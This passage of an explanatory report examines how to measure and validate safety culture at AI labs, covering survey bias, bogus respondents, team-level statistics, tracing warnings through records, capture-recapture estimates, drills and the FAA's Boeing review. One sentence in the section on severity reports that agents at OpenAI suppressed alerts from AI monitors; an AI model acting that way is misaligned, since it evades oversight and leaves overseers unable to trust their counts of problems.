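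Some groups may also be less likely to reply than others. In the invented lab, suppose 60% of the nine contented teams reply, but only a quarter of the testers, because the rest are busy or have given up on surveys. That leaves 108 people averaging 6 and five averaging 2, which raises the company's mean from 5.6 to 5.8. With five replies, the testing team also falls below NIH's minimum of 10, so it gets no separate result. The opposite could happen if angry staff are the most likely to reply, so the direction of the error can't be inferred from a low response rate alone.

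To find out whether non-response distorted the answers, the lab needs to know something about the people who didn't reply. *Experiences of a Health System’s Faculty, Staff, and Trainees’ Career Development* describes a survey that the head of a Utah health system emailed to 27,700 people. The survey was anonymous so that employees could speak freely, so nobody could compare those who replied with those who didn't.

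Murdoch and colleagues found a way round this. They gave each questionnaire a code for broad facts such as age group and branch of service, which many veterans shared. When a form came back, the researchers deleted that person's entry from their files, so only the non-respondents' codes remained at the end. A lab could do the same with facts such as type of work and seniority. The researchers disguised their code as part of a return address, but a lab should not hide its code, because many of its staff inspect software for a living and could well find it. The lab should tell everyone about the code and accept that some will decline as a result.

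Payment can also raise response rates. Veterans offered $20 replied more often than those offered $10 (68% against 53%). Time to answer during paid working hours would probably suit AI researchers better than cash. A 15-minute survey of 200 people would take 50 working hours in total.

Staff surveys can leave out people who have quit. AHRQ tells hospitals to take former staff off the list before sending out the survey, and the Partnership for Public Service excluded federal employees who had recently departed. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the current workforce, but it can also raise a score without anything getting better. If ten of the 20 testers at the invented lab resign in frustration and nobody replaces them, the lab's mean rises to 5.8. A survey sent to current staff in October 2026 would have missed Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September.

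An outside firm could ask everyone who leaves the same questions a few months after they go. Leavers have less to fear from their old manager, although they may still hold shares or want a reference. Some will be bitter, and others will have left for more money and have nothing to report. The firm would need to report their scores separately from those of current staff, because combining them would make the average harder to interpret.

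### Believers and newcomers

People who join a lab because of its safety mission could distort the score in either direction. One may give a 6 for a slow reply because she admires the founders and assumes there is a good reason for the delay. Another may give a 3 because he thinks the stakes are enormous and expects near-perfection. A lab that recruits many people like him could score below a careless competitor whose staff expect little.

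One remedy is to have everyone also rate the same invented lab, a technique survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. The description might be of a tester who reports a fault, gets a polite acknowledgement the next day and hears nothing more before the release. If two engineers both give their own lab a 5, but one gives the invented lab a 6 and the other gives it a 3, the first thinks her lab is worse than the invented one and the second thinks his is better. Each description makes the survey longer. The method also assumes that people judge both labs by the same standard, but a true believer may well judge her own lab more harshly.

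Rapid hiring is more likely to push scores up. *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)* (Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2025) used data on more than 10,000 healthcare workers and found that people with less than a year on a team felt more psychologically safe than their longer-serving colleagues, though the difference shrank as they stayed. The proposed explanation is that colleagues accept gaps in a newcomer's knowledge but expect more of people who have been there longer. *Years together don't make speaking up easier* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports related Norwegian research, which found that working together for years doesn't automatically make a workplace feel safer.

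If newcomers average 5.8 and everyone else 5.2, a lab where 20% of staff are new will score 5.32. If hiring raises that share to 50%, the score rises to 5.50, though nobody has changed their mind. Newcomers may also never have had a warning to pass on, so they know the least about what happens to warnings.

The lab could publish scores by length of service, or adjust each survey to the same mix of new and long-serving staff. But every extra breakdown makes the groups smaller and people easier to identify. In the study by Bransby and colleagues, a strong departmental climate slowed the decline in newcomers' scores, so the lab should check whether scores fall among people in their second and third years.

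Reorganisation can also distort the answers. Five of DORA's statements are about "my team", which at a fast-growing company may be a different group of people in September than it was in March. Asking about the team where someone spent most of the past six months would help, but it would also score the new manager on the old manager's work.

### When the score starts to matter

Suppose the invented lab's board decides that no manager gets a bonus if their team scores below 5. Everyone in the team now has a reason to answer 5 or more, including people who dislike the manager but don't want to be blamed for the loss. Managers have easier methods than asking for good marks:

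- They can leave the testing team's contractors off the list of staff.
- They can hold the survey in the week after the company pays its bonuses.
- They can split the 20 testers into three teams of six or seven, so that none reaches a minimum of 10 responses. The testers' scores then appear only inside the company's 5.6.

Whoever writes the questions has even more room to shape the results. When the US government made its agencies responsible for their own staff surveys, it dropped several required questions, including one on whether employees believed the results would be used to improve their agency. Partnership for Public Service notes that agencies also no longer have to publish their response rates and methods. An agency with unhappy staff could now look much like one with happy staff, though none of this proves that anyone intended to hide anything.

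A lab could have an outside body set the questions, staff list, team boundaries and date before the survey starts, and publish them all. This would be slower and more expensive, and managers would resent it. Keeping the scores out of pay decisions would remove much of the pressure on staff, but executives may then ignore the results. AHRQ suggests a milder incentive, such as a catered lunch for any unit where at least 75% of staff respond. Rewarding participation is safer than rewarding high scores, although colleagues may pester anyone who would rather not reply.

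### False respondents

An outside group that can't get a lab's staff list has to rely on people who come forward, and some of them may not work there. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of catching bogus respondents among 11,114 people in an American online poll. One was to ask about experiences that respondents almost certainly hadn't had. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% claimed at least one of four such experiences.

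False respondents also tended to say yes to everything. DORA's six statements are all worded favourably, so they would raise the score. If 82% of respondents were genuine and averaged 4, and 18% were false and always ticked 7, the overall average would be 4.5.

Removing people who fell for the trap questions nearly eliminated the habit of saying yes, but demanding proof of identity made it worse. Mercer asked for names and addresses and kept only people who matched a voter database, which removed 64% of the sample. The share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions then rose from 7% to 12%, because most of the people who refused to give their details were genuine respondents. Requiring a work email address in a survey of AI lab staff could similarly exclude the cautious employees whose answers researchers most want.

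Many of Mercer's false respondents were probably after rewards, whereas a survey about AI labs is more likely to attract activists, competitors or loyal employees who answer twice. To verify respondents, the Partnership for Public Service asked federal staff for personal email addresses, which it deleted after cleaning the data. A lab willing to cooperate could instead hand out single-use codes, but staff would have to believe that it kept no record of who got which code.

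Language models make false answers harder to spot. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) re-examined four of their own surveys and found answers that seemed to come from AI, even though the surveys had used attention checks and questions about programming. Removing these respondents left most tick-box results about the same but had more effect on how the researchers interpreted the written comments. The researchers identified suspicious answers mainly by their similarity to one another, so they can't be sure which were false. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) gives a reason why ordinary checks can fail. It found that language models are good at expressing plausible opinions, which is what attitude surveys ask for.

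*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends asking respondents about their use of AI, adding open-ended attention checks and recording keystrokes. Keystroke recording would be a poor choice here, because staff at AI labs would notice it and stop believing any promise of anonymity. They also have an honest reason to use a language model, since it can disguise their writing style. A researcher who deletes every comment that looks AI-written may therefore delete comments from the employees most afraid of being identified.

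### When does an average describe a team?

Even with honest answers from everybody, somebody has to decide whether to report one score for the company, one for each team or neither. Researchers usually check this with three statistics. The first two use the same terms as the reliability formula for SOPS, with teams in place of hospitals (B for the variance between teams, W for the variance within them, n for the people in each):

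ICC(1) = B / (B + W)

ICC(2) = B / (B + W/n)

ICC(1), an intraclass correlation coefficient, is the share of the variation in answers that is associated with which team people are in. *Development and psychometric properties of a questionnaire to assess barriers to feeding*, a study of intensive care units, gives 0.05 to 0.20 as its typical range in organisations. ICC(2) is the reliability of a team's average. In that study, a team's average counted as reliable if ICC(2) was above 0.60.

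The third statistic, r_wg(j), is about agreement within one group. For j items on a scale with A possible answers,

r_wg(j) = j(1 − v) / [j(1 − v) + v], where v = average item variance / [(A² − 1)/12]

The figure in square brackets at the end is the variance we would expect if people picked answers at random, which is 4 on a seven-point scale. If everyone gives the same answer, v is 0 and the index is 1. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*, a study of Swedish pharmacies, describes values above 0.70 as acceptable support for using a group's average.

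Now suppose that the invented lab's teams keep their averages of 6 and 2 on all six DORA items, but that answers within each team have a variance of 1. The ten team averages have a variance of 1.6. With 20 people per team, chance alone would produce 0.05 of this, so B is 1.55.

| | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(1) for an item | 0.61 | Which team people are in makes a large difference to their answers |
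| ICC(2) for an item | 0.97 | Each team's average is stable enough to compare with the others |
| r_wg(6) for the testing team | 0.95 | The testers broadly agree, so 2 describes them fairly |
| r_wg(6) for the whole company | 0.80 | By convention, 5.6 describes the company fairly |

The last result is plainly wrong, because the index exceeds 0.70 even though a tenth of the staff hold nearly the opposite view from everyone else. This is partly because the index rises with the number of items. On a single item, the company would score only 0.40. The very high ICC(1) shows that the lab should report each team separately.

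Another precaution is to count low scorers. *Patient safety climate profiles across time*, a Swiss study, reports the share of people who score at the bottom of a scale and treats more than 10% as a sign of trouble. If all 20 testers and nobody else at the invented lab scored low, the share would be exactly 10%, which does not exceed that threshold. Counting only the testing team would give 100%.

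Real teams differ much less than these invented ones. *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture* (Sorra and Dyer, 2010) analysed answers from 50,513 staff in 2,267 American hospital units. The average ICC(1) for an item was 0.10 between units and 0.05 between hospitals. With an ICC(1) of 0.10, a team needs 14 respondents to reach an ICC(2) of 0.60, and a team of six reaches only 0.40. *Effects of Hierarchical Unit Culture and Power Distance Orientation on Nurses' Silence* reports higher values for nursing units on a five-item measure of hierarchy, with an ICC(1) of 0.15 and an ICC(2) of 0.70, which implies about 13 nurses per unit.

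None of these statistics can detect a shared pretence. If every tester is afraid and ticks 7, their agreement is perfect.

### The same question, a different meaning

Comparing two groups' averages requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items work in the same way in both. We can write one person's answer to an item as

answer = τ + λ × climate + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer responds to the real climate, and τ is the item's starting point.

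Researchers and product staff may read DORA's statement that failures are treated as opportunities to improve differently. A researcher may think of failed experiments, which are routine and upset nobody, while someone on the product side may think of a three-hour nighttime outage. If λ is 1 for both groups, but τ is 2 for researchers and 1 for product staff, then a real climate of 4 in both groups will lead researchers to answer 6 and product staff 5. A board would mistake this difference in what people call failure for a difference in culture.

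Researchers test for this by fitting the same statistical model to both groups in stages. They first check that the same items belong together in each group. They then require each item's λ to be the same in both groups, and finally its τ as well. If the model fits noticeably worse at any stage, the groups differ on whatever the researchers made equal at that stage. Researchers commonly accept a fall of up to 0.01 in the comparative fit index, which measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated.

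If the values of λ are equal across groups, a researcher can compare how strongly culture correlates with another variable in each group. To compare the groups' averages, the researcher also needs equal values of τ. If only one item's values differ between groups, the researcher can allow for that difference and rely on the other items. This is called partial invariance, and Trinkenreich and colleagues found it between leaders and other staff at Globant.

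The test needs a few hundred people per group, so a large lab could compare its researchers with its product staff, but it couldn't compare a team of 20 testers with any other group. Testing executives would be even harder. Hammer, Ernstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Psychometric properties of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, examined a version of the hospital survey for top management using replies from 551 German medical directors, which is more people than run all the frontier AI labs combined.

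Translation is a further problem when comparing American and Chinese labs. If the Chinese wording for "messengers" even slightly suggested "informers", staff might be less troubled by the idea of punishing them, and disagreement with the second DORA statement would mean something different in each country.

Healthcare surveys have not always carried over intact from one country to another:

- *Patient safety in surgical environments* applied the original structure of the American hospital survey to surgical staff in Norway, and two of the 12 scales had a reliability of only about 0.6.
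- *The safety attitudes questionnaire for out-of-hours service in primary healthcare* concluded that the Croatian version may not be suitable for international comparison.
- Nie, Mao and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital survey on patient safety culture in China*, used a modified translation that covered ten dimensions, whereas the American original has 12.

The Croatian study suggests that comparing countries item by item may be the best option. This avoids relying on scales that no longer work when translated, but a single item can still have a different τ in each country.

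In *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals*, 73% of answers about feedback on errors were positive at one Hungarian hospital, compared with 29% across two Spanish ones. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether the hospitals treat their staff differently, people read the questions differently, or both. National averages may also hide large differences between hospitals. On communication openness, the two Spanish hospitals scored 56% and 37%, although the four countries did not differ significantly.

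### Six labs are too few

Suppose that six labs solve all these problems, and a researcher wants to know whether those with better scores have fewer serious incidents. For n labs, the smallest correlation that counts as significant at the 5% level is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the usual critical value for n − 2 degrees of freedom. With six labs, t is 2.776 and r is 0.81. The culture score would have to account for about two-thirds of the differences between labs, far more than in any of the larger hospital studies. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of six labs would find it only about one time in ten. For an observed correlation of 0.30 to be significant, the researcher would need 44 labs.

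Surveying more people doesn't help, because 10,000 respondents at six companies still provide only six pairs of survey scores and incident counts. The incidents are also too few to rank the labs reliably. If six equally safe labs each had one serious incident a year on average, chance alone would usually leave about two labs with none in a given year and one or two labs with two or more.

Teams are a more promising unit to compare. With 60 teams, the threshold falls to about 0.25. Sorra and Dyer's figures also suggest that teams may differ more than labs do, since answers varied more between hospital units than between hospitals. Comparing teams could show whether high-scoring ones send more of their warnings upward. But all 60 have the same chief executive, so the comparison could hardly show whether labs with better scores have executives who listen. Teams also do different work, and a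 team that tests for cyberattacks will find more faults than one that writes documentation.

The other option is to survey the same teams repeatedly and see whether changes in a team's score go with changes in what happens to its warnings. This controls for anything constant about a team, such as its type of work. Twelve quarterly surveys provide less information than twelve independent ones, because a team's score in June will usually resemble its score in March. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of safety culture to personality and safety climate to mood. A survey held the month after an attack like the one on Hugging Face would mostly measure climate.

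Repeated surveys also need the same people to answer each time. At a lab that grows by 50% a year, those who could have taken the first survey will make up only 44% of staff two years later, even if nobody leaves. Following individuals would require giving each person a lasting private code, and eight linked surveys from one tester would be much easier to recognise than a single form.

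## How could survey answers be checked against actual warnings?

The engineer would tick "yes" because she never sees what her manager wrote. Anyone who compares her message with the papers for the release meeting will see that the point about the threshold is missing. Checks like this don't depend on what staff think of the lab, so they could show whether survey scores are related to what happens to warnings. Hospitals have tried several such checks on medical errors and test results, but no AI lab appears to have published results from one.

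### Following findings through the files

The most direct check is to take problems known to have occurred and look for each one in the organisation's records. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* describes how inspectors at the US health department took patient harm events from their own earlier study and asked the hospitals whether their reporting or surveillance systems had recorded them.

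Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports how many harm events hospitals recorded, investigated and acted on. Hospitals responded about 266 events. They had no record of 49%, and inspectors couldn't tell whether they had recorded another 16%. The other 94 events were recorded, and 48 of those had enough information to follow further. The hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made changes after 11.

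In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because their hospital defined harm narrowly, so fear doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gaps. The engineer's manager made a similar judgment by filing the frozen machines under infrastructure. Hospitals were also no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, so a lab shouldn't assume that its worst findings will reach decision-makers because they are severe. Hospitals still did better than in 2012, when, *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review says, the inspectors reported that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events.

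Most of the recorded events were found through reviews of medical records or live monitoring of patients, so the study is better evidence about detecting harm than about speaking up. A lab that copied it would need to record who or what first raised each finding.

Suppose outside reviewers re-read an AI lab's test logs for the past year, identify 40 serious findings, and then search for each one in the lab's reports and decision documents.

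| Stage | Findings | Share of all 40 | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test logs | 40 | 100% | |
| Written up by staff | 30 | 75% | 75% |
| In the decision document | 24 | 60% | 80% |
| There with severity intact | 18 | 45% | 75% |
| Answered with a reason | 15 | 38% | 83% |

If the lab counts only the findings it wrote up, it can truthfully tell the board that 80% reach the decision document. The reviewers get 60% because they include the ten findings that nobody wrote up. Fewer than 40% of findings reach the end, even though no stage loses more than a quarter.

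Forty findings is a small number for comparing labs. If they are a random sample, a measured 60% is compatible with a true figure from about 45% to 75%. The reviewers also have to define "serious" before they start, or they will be tempted to include whatever later caused trouble.

Checks should trace findings to decisions about internal use as well as release, because a finding can appear in the release document on time but months too late for the decision to let staff use the model. In answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, at least one developer said that outside safety tests had finished only after broad use of the model inside the company. OpenAI answered that models with "Critical" capabilities would need extra safeguards during development whether or not it released them, and that it had no such models.

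Re-reading everything by hand would take a lot of work, but software can do some of the tracing. In *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) searched 14 years of records from the US veterans' health system. For each of six kinds of test, a program found abnormal results and checked whether a suitable next step followed within a set period, which ranged from 30 days to seven months. It left out patients who didn't need follow-up, such as those with a terminal illness. On average, between 25% and 56% of a facility's abnormal results seemed to lack timely follow-up, depending on the test.

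Earlier checks had found that such flags were right 56% to 82% of the time, so someone still has to read the flagged files. Tracing can also show whether follow-up improved with a reform. The health system in the study had spent about $2 billion on reorganising care into coordinated teams, which was associated with only a short-lived improvement in follow-up for most of the tests.

A lab could flag every serious finding that has no linked decision after, say, three working days. This would catch findings that stall after somebody writes them up but miss the ten that nobody wrote up.

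### Was there an answer, and was it in time?

Answers are easy to miscount. Li, Paoloni and colleagues (2020), in *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, studied scans and X-rays of patients already sent home from an Australian emergency department. Of 553 abnormal reports, 396 (72%) showed some sign that a doctor had acknowledged them. Outside doctors judged 54 of the other 157 to be clinically significant, including a suspected fracture and a possible lung tumour. The hospital then required doctors to click a button for every report, and in the same month a year later the acknowledgement rate was 100%.

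Li and colleagues point out that clicking to acknowledge an alert doesn't mean anybody helped the patient. They cite studies of an alert system in which acknowledged results were as likely to lack timely follow-up as unacknowledged ones. They recommend that doctors also choose an action from a list, such as contacting the patient, so the hospital can track what happens next.

An AI lab with an "acknowledge" button would probably reach 100% acknowledgment too, but its board would learn very little from that. The share of findings closed with a written reason is more informative, especially if someone outside the project reads a sample of the reasons. For example, the reason "Rerun after launch" shows that the executive didn't understand what the frozen machines meant for the threshold.

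A lab's median response time can mislead when it leaves out unanswered findings. If a lab answers 15 of 40 findings in a median of two days, it looks responsive, even though it never answered the other 25. The lab should treat those as still waiting and report how many of all 40 it answered before the decision each one concerned.

### Does the severity survive?

Two people who don't know how the release turned out could compare the original message with each later summary to decide whether the warning kept its severity. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models summarise logs of computer incidents, has a scoring scheme they could adapt. It compares a summary with a reference account on seven points, including how much uncertainty the summary expresses, and marks each point "yes", "partial minor", "partial major" or "no". The manager's line about infrastructure problems might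 get a "partial minor" for what happened to the machines but would get a "no" for the threshold.

The readers should mark exaggeration as well as omission. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) gave the first person in each of 15 chains some articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. Each person then told the next about it, in chains of up to ten people. In one typical chain, only three of the 30 pieces of information in the first conversation were still present in the last, and all three were distorted.

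People were more likely to pass on statements about harm than reassuring ones, so the messages became more alarming on average even as they lost content. But people also tended to shift the message towards their own opinion, and those who saw little danger emphasized the reassuring parts. The correlation between opinion and filtering was weak (0.25), and these were conversations about a chemical rather than written reports to a boss. Still, the results suggest that one manager could tone down a finding that another would exaggerate.

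A fixed form may prevent some of the loss of information. *Standardised proformas improve patient handover* reports that a structured form raised the share of required information doctors passed on about injured patients from 73% to 93%. A lab's form could have a compulsory box for the number of runs that failed to start.

At an AI lab, a language model may well write the summary. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a patient whose systolic blood pressure reached 177, against a threshold of 140, but the AI summary said it "remained within normal limits". The summary was fluent and on topic, so a check that only compared wording might have passed it. The paper argues that omitting real abnormalities may be a bigger safety risk in such summaries than making up information.

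Doctors' feedback in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) supports the same conclusion, with complaints that AI note-takers often omit or poorly summarise discussions of surgical risks. However, a language model sorted that feedback into themes, so "often" is the model's wording rather than a count.

An AI summariser is easier to test than a manager because a lab can insert the information about the frozen machines into 200 different weekly reports and count how many summaries still mention the 9%.

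Alerts from AI monitors belong in the first row of the table, alongside the findings in the test logs. The lab needs to store them where the monitored agents can't change them, because agents at OpenAI were able to suppress alerts. If an alert disappears before anyone counts it, the total shrinks and the share that reaches decision-makers looks higher than it is.

### Asking about cases

Some worries never enter a log, such as a doubt about whether a safeguard would hold up under pressure. Confidential interviews can bring these out if the interviewer asks about particular cases, because people's general confidence is a poor guide to how well they pass on information. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, senior trainees watched junior doctors hand over patients 38 times. They saw failures in half of the handovers, and in ten the doctor passed on incorrect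 information. Yet 67% of the junior doctors felt very or fairly confident about their handovers.

Interviews and reviews of records find different things. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* reports 85 errors found in a review of records and 69 accounts of possible errors given by 17 of 26 staff in interviews. Some of those accounts were hypothetical, so the two numbers can't simply be added.

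de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, found large differences between sources at a Dutch hospital. Problems with diagnosis made up 0.8% of the items in staff incident reports, 9.7% of those in patients' complaints, and 16% of those in reviews of the charts of patients who had died. They suggest that doctors may not notice a wrong diagnosis for a long time, or may notice it and see no point in reporting it. A lab that relied only on its incident reports could likewise overlook a whole type of failure.

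An interviewer at a lab might ask, "What was the most serious problem you saw in the past six months, and whom did you tell?" and then look for that problem in the lab's records. The interviewer could also ask people who are leaving, since they may remember findings from teams that no longer exist.

### Drills

In a drill, the organisers plant the findings, so they know how many there are. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* uses recordings from a hospital simulation that an AI lab could adapt. Thirty doctors each received a scripted briefing on four patients and then started a shift, during which a nurse phoned about some of these patients and about other patients. Each doctor then handed six patients over to a colleague, played by the lead researcher. The researchers knew what each doctor had been told, so they could compare it with what the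 doctor passed on.

A lab could plant 70 frozen runs in the log of a mock test and see whether anyone tells the decision-maker that the true success rate may be above the threshold. Unlike most of the other checks, this also tests whether anybody notices the problem.

The lab should tell staff that it runs drills, but not which findings are fake. The researchers who tested the handover form told doctors that they were collecting the sheets to try out a database, because doctors who knew the real purpose might have changed their behaviour. If a lab misled its staff like this, they might not believe its next promise of confidentiality. However, staff who know about the drills will probably read their logs more carefully during a month with drills, so the results will look better than ordinary practice.

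A worse danger is that somebody dismisses a real warning as a drill. One named person should be able to say within minutes whether a finding is fake, and should remove any fake one before it can affect a real release. Aviation has a comparable rule. Observers who watch crews during normal work intervene only when a safety problem is imminent, according to Key and colleagues.

Drills are better at showing where messages stop than at estimating how many get through. If six of ten planted findings reach the decision-maker, the true rate could be between about 26% and 88%.

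### Estimating what nobody recorded

Now take a lab that can't afford to re-read its logs. Its records contain 30 serious findings. In confidential interviews, staff describe 20, of which 12 are also in the records. The records therefore contain 60% of the findings from the interviews. If they contain the same share of all findings, the total is

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different findings, so about 12 are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals.

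*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) applied the formula to work injuries in Sweden in 2013. The official register contained 70,063 injuries and an insurer's records contained 44,075, with 31,189 on both lists. The formula gives about 99,000 injuries in total, including about 16,000 on neither list. Kreshpaj and colleagues put the average number missing at 13,522, but their percentages for separate groups of workers fit 16,000 better.

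An estimated 22.6% of injuries to people in insecure jobs were on neither list, compared with 15.0% for people in secure jobs. Severe injuries were much less likely to be missing. The estimate was 3.4% for injuries that led to a hospital stay and 18.1% for those that needed no specialist or hospital care. Contractors who test AI models may be in a similar position to people in insecure jobs.

The method can also show how much each source misses. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, estimated that voluntary notifications picked up 6.1% of all cases, while a review of patients picked up 75%.

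The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a finding no more or less likely to be on the other. Fear would break that assumption, because an engineer who is too frightened to write something down may also keep quiet in an interview. If the lab has another 30 findings that nobody dares to mention, the true total is 80, but the lists don't change, so the formula still gives 50.

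One list can also affect what appears on the other, which biases the estimate. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where the doctor who examines a body probably hears that the death was work-related once the police and labour inspectors know about it. At a lab, an interviewer who had read the records might prompt people to mention what was in them. If that raised the overlap from 12 to 16, the estimate would drop to about 38. If staff instead left out findings they had already written up, and the overlap fell to 8, the estimate would rise to 75.

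Researchers can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three, and exit interviews could supply another. Researchers can also use a formula that handles dependence better, such as Chao's lower bound, which *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* applied to infections. For the lab in the example, Chao's formula gives 52. But no formula can count warnings that fear keeps off every list, so the lab should report its estimate as a probable minimum.

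Someone also has to recognise when two descriptions refer to the same finding. De Feijter's team couldn't do this at the Dutch hospital because the reports were anonymous. If the lab missed two of the 12 matches, its estimate would rise from 50 to 60.

### A plan that the survey could fail

Key and colleagues found that only 32% of the studies they reviewed had tested whether safety culture surveys predict anything, perhaps because objective data are hard to collect. They also described a process for assessing culture that starts with a focus group, followed by a survey, a review of incident reports and other records, more focus groups, and an action plan, after which the whole process is repeated. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but none of the steps would lead anyone to abandon the survey.

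A lab that wanted to know whether its survey worked could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers, managers and executives explain in interviews what each item means to them. The lab rewrites any item that they understand differently.
2. A few teams take a pilot version. The lab looks at who skips which questions, and whether anyone could identify a respondent from the results.
3. The lab writes down what result would count as failure and gives a copy to somebody outside the company.
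4. All teams take the survey. Over the next six months, people who haven't seen the scores trace each team's serious findings to the relevant decisions.
5. A year later, the lab repeats both the survey and the tracing.

The lab could trace five findings from each of 60 teams and compare each team's survey score with the share of its findings that reach decision-makers intact and in time. It might conclude that the survey has failed this check if the correlation is below 0.25, roughly the smallest that would be statistically significant with 60 teams.

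Even with a decent correlation, high scores could falsely reassure the board about some teams. The lab might therefore also declare failure if more than four of the 20 highest-scoring teams lost at least three of their five findings.

A useful survey could fail this test because both measurements are noisy. The expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the traced share)

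If the true correlation is 0.4 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the lab should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.22, which counts as failure. Tracing ten findings per team would raise the expected correlation to about 0.25. The lab needs to do this calculation before it starts, because lowering the passing threshold afterwards would defeat its purpose.

The repeat survey would show whether changes in the score can be trusted. Clay-Williams and colleagues reviewed a successful hospital programme in which scores dipped early on. If a lab's scores similarly fell while more of its warnings got through, the board couldn't use the survey to track progress, though it might still be useful for comparing teams at one time.

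Counting reports wouldn't be enough to check the survey answers. Key and colleagues note that a new reporting programme usually brings many reports at first, perhaps followed by fewer as managers fix the problems. Edmondson's research in hospital departments likewise showed that more reported errors can be a sign of openness.

### Who should hold the data?

Tracing a warning requires the details that an anonymous survey leaves out: who found the problem, whom they told, and what that person wrote next. In a team of four, a chart showing that a warning stopped at the second message is enough for readers to identify the engineer and her manager.

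Executives shouldn't hold this information, because they will be the last people some of the warnings reached. The lab's internal auditors understand the work and may already have access to the records, but staff may doubt their independence. An outside body would be easier to trust, but the lab would have to let it see test results for unreleased models, possibly including results from weapons-related tests.

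As a reasonable compromise, the auditors could trace the records while an outside body conducts the interviews and works out which findings appear on both lists. The outside body could do the matching on the lab's premises and report only totals. The board needs the number of findings lost at each stage and the result of the validation, neither of which requires names.

Waiting also helps protect the people involved. De Feijter and colleagues used older reports so that nobody could trace an incident back to staff or patients. A lab could wait six months after a release before tracing its findings, but the results would come too late to help with that release.

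No one can promise staff complete secrecy. A state attorney general would want to see a list of warnings that a company lost, and California has already subpoenaed OpenAI. Interviewers should explain this to staff before each interview. The outside body could also set a fixed schedule for destroying the key that links people to findings, although it might have to keep the key once a lawsuit was likely.

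Managers need protection as well. Key and colleagues say that reporting programmes work best when they are voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. If the lab punishes the manager who shortened the engineer's message, other managers may start to pass on bad news by phone, leaving no written record to trace.

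## What happened when other industries put culture surveys to official use?

Officials in aviation, offshore oil and nuclear power have had to decide who should run a culture survey and how to respond to a bad result. In the cases below, they mostly treated a bad result as a reason to ask more questions, and none attached a penalty to a score.

### The expert panel at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some Boeing employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the agency surveyed company engineers about this work. Levin reports in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35% raised issues such as conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, and that the agency opened a new review of the company.

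Congress also ordered an outside review of how Boeing manages safety. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and published its findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. It used seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had already run, rather than running its own, and sorted the answers into positive and negative. It also read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each lasting at least an hour. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of the board.

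The union surveys were valuable because Boeing's managers had not chosen the questions. But outsiders can't check how the panel weighed them against the company's own surveys. The panel had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report, and the panel's findings give no survey scores. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

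The panel is best known for finding a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture, but its findings about reporting are more useful for studying warnings. Boeing had launched an online reporting portal called Speak Up in 2019, but staff distrusted its anonymity and preferred telling their manager to using any formal system. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded or resolved the concerns that managers received this way. The engineer's warning about the frozen machines also got lost between a manager who heard it and the people above.

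People who filed a report did not consistently learn what came of it, and the report might be investigated by a manager who set their pay. Boeing had a slogan for this, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening. A survey that asked only whether staff speak up would not have detected the problem.

The panel made 53 recommendations and gave Boeing six months to write an action plan. It wanted the company to document and track every safety concern raised informally with a manager. It also wanted regular culture surveys, with outside organisations helping with the assessments and leaders reporting on corrective actions until these were complete.

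### What has happened at Boeing since

On 5 January 2024, weeks before the expert panel finished its report, the cover over an unused exit blew off a new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a comprehensive plan addressing the findings of both the expert panel and a special audit (FAA, 2024). Because the accident and the report came less than two months apart, we can't tell how much of what Boeing did next was due to the report.

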